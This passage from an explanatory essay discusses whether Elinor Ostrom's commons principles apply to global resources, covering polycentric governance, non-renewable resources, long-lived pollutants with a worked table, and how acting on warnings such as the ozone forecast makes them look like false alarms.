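The researchers found support at this scale for clear boundaries, monitoring, sanctions, rules that fit local conditions and ways to settle disputes. They found no support for two other principles, that monitors answer to users and that governments respect users' right to organise. Scientists and campaign groups mattered more than they do in villages. The researchers chose cases they already knew and presented the results as hypotheses, so the list of principles is far from settled. Stern, for instance, thinks boundaries make no sense for a global resource, although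 they clearly do for a river or a reef.

The reef's managers controlled fishing, but fishing rules could not stop the warming water and land pollution caused by people outside their authority.

### Ostrom's position and her critics

Ostrom never claimed that village institutions would work unchanged for the planet. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, a 1996 paper that she wrote with Michael McGinnis, argues that the underlying problem is similar at both scales, so the principles of successful cooperation should be similar too. Three years later, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), were more cautious. They gave six reasons why global resources are harder:

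- There are far more people to organise.
- Cultures and levels of wealth differ widely.
- The resources affect one another, as climate and biodiversity do.
- Change is so fast that past lessons go out of date.
- Treaties need each country's consent, so some governments can hold out for special favours.
- People who ruin a local resource can sometimes move, but there is nowhere to go if they ruin the planet.

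They still thought that the local cases offered a starting point, and that the trust and communication required would be "beyond precedent, but not beyond possibility". One of their examples, the grasslands where Mongolia, Russia and China meet, was already fairly large. Satellite images showed serious damage to about three-quarters of the Russian pasture and more than a third of the Chinese, but only a tenth of the Mongolian. Mongolia had let herders keep their shared pastures and seasonal movements, while Russia and China had settled herders in state collectives, and China had later divided the land among households. The contrast is evidence against the idea that only state or private ownership can work, but the three countries also differed in other ways that affect grass, such as population density.

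Ostrom's main proposal for large problems was polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities at different levels can act on their own. She came to the idea through California's water agencies and later through studies of American police departments, where a mix of large and small forces could do better than a single big one. Different communities can try different rules, so one bad rule does not ruin every resource in a region. For the climate, this meant that cities, states and companies should not wait for a single world treaty, though by acting alone they may simply push emissions elsewhere. Stern pointed out that letting local bodies make their own rules can be counterproductive when they can pass the damage on to others, and that higher authorities may have to restrict them in some ways and help them in others.

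Araral (2014), in *Ostrom, Hardin and the commons*, argued that Ostrom's criticism of Hardin holds for small, locally governed resources but that Hardin was largely right about large ones. Most of the evidence for self-government is indeed local, but the evidence from large resources does not support Hardin's remedies either. The cod collapsed under a national government, and the ozone treaty succeeded without a world government or private owners. The countries that signed the treaty made their own rules, which is closer to Ostrom's account than to Hardin's. Dietz and colleagues, including Ostrom, recommended a mixture of government, markets and self-government, with institutions at several levels, and called themselves "guardedly optimistic" about the oceans and the climate.

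### Ores, oil and lasting pollution

Commons research offers little help with resources that never grow back, because Ostrom deliberately left them out. Users of an ore deposit have no sustainable yearly harvest to agree on, because mining can continue indefinitely only if the amount extracted keeps falling. World3's resource stock in 1970, about 250 years of use at that year's rate, would never run out if use fell by 0.4 per cent a year. Whether people could live well as use fell depends more on recycling and substitutes than on rules for sharing.

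Ores and oil are also often not strictly common-pool resources, since a company or a state can usually keep others out of a mine or oil field. The owner has a reason to save some for later if the price will rise. The carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is a harder commons problem because nobody owns the atmosphere.

Long-lasting pollution behaves like a stock with a very slow outflow. If nature removes a gas in proportion to how much is there, the average time that the gas stays in the air determines how hard it is to stop. The ozone-depleting gases last from about 2 to 550 years. Suppose that a gas is building up by 4 per cent a year:

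| Average time in the air | Cut in emissions needed just to stop the rise | Time for half the gas to clear after emissions end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7% | 1.4 years |
| 20 years | 44% | 14 years |
| 100 years | 80% | 69 years |
| 550 years | 96% | 380 years |

If a gas has a lifetime of 100 years, nature removes 1 per cent of it a year. For the stock to grow by 4 per cent a year, emissions must equal 5 per cent of it, so holding the stock steady requires cutting emissions by four-fifths. Because such gases are removed slowly, the ozone layer will take a long time to recover, although production of the gases that deplete it has nearly stopped. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, but Stern cites research showing that its effect on the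 climate lasts for at least a millennium.

Most of Ostrom's communities learned by trial and error, which fails when damage appears long after its cause. Alanya's fishermen could try a rota for a season and then change it. By the time people see the damage from a long-lived gas, they are already committed to decades more of it, so they must act earlier, on a forecast.

### Warnings that people act on

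If people act on a forecast, it may look wrong afterwards. Scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that continued CFC production would destroy much of the ozone layer. Production stopped, which prevented that loss, but someone who judged the warning only by the outcome would call it a false alarm.

Timely responses to warnings make collapse forecasts look less accurate than they were. Suppose forecasters issue twenty warnings, ten of them justified, and governments respond in time to half of the justified warnings and half of the unjustified ones. Only five collapses follow, so the forecasters appear to have been right a quarter of the time, when they were right half the time.

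A forecast of collapse should be judged as a conditional claim that the resource will collapse if people carry on as before. If they carried on and it didn't collapse, the forecast was wrong. If they changed course, the outcome alone is weak evidence either way. But the world always changes somewhat, so a forecaster could pass off almost any failed prediction as a successful warning. A forecaster who uses this defence should be able to show that the change was large enough to prevent the collapse and that the mechanism behind the forecast is real.

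There is good evidence that action on the ozone warning prevented much of the damage it predicted. CFC production fell steeply, measurements confirmed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and concentrations of the gases in the air levelled off as expected. A similar defence of *The Limits to Growth* would be much weaker, because the world did not adopt the limits on births and investment that the stabilised runs required. Birth rates have fallen and many countries have cut pollution, but anyone who credits these changes with averting a collapse would have to calculate how much difference they made.

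A reassuring forecast can also lead to decisions that make it wrong. In the 1980s, Canadian scientists forecast that the cod would recover. The government responded by issuing more licences and subsidising boats, which helped prevent the recovery.
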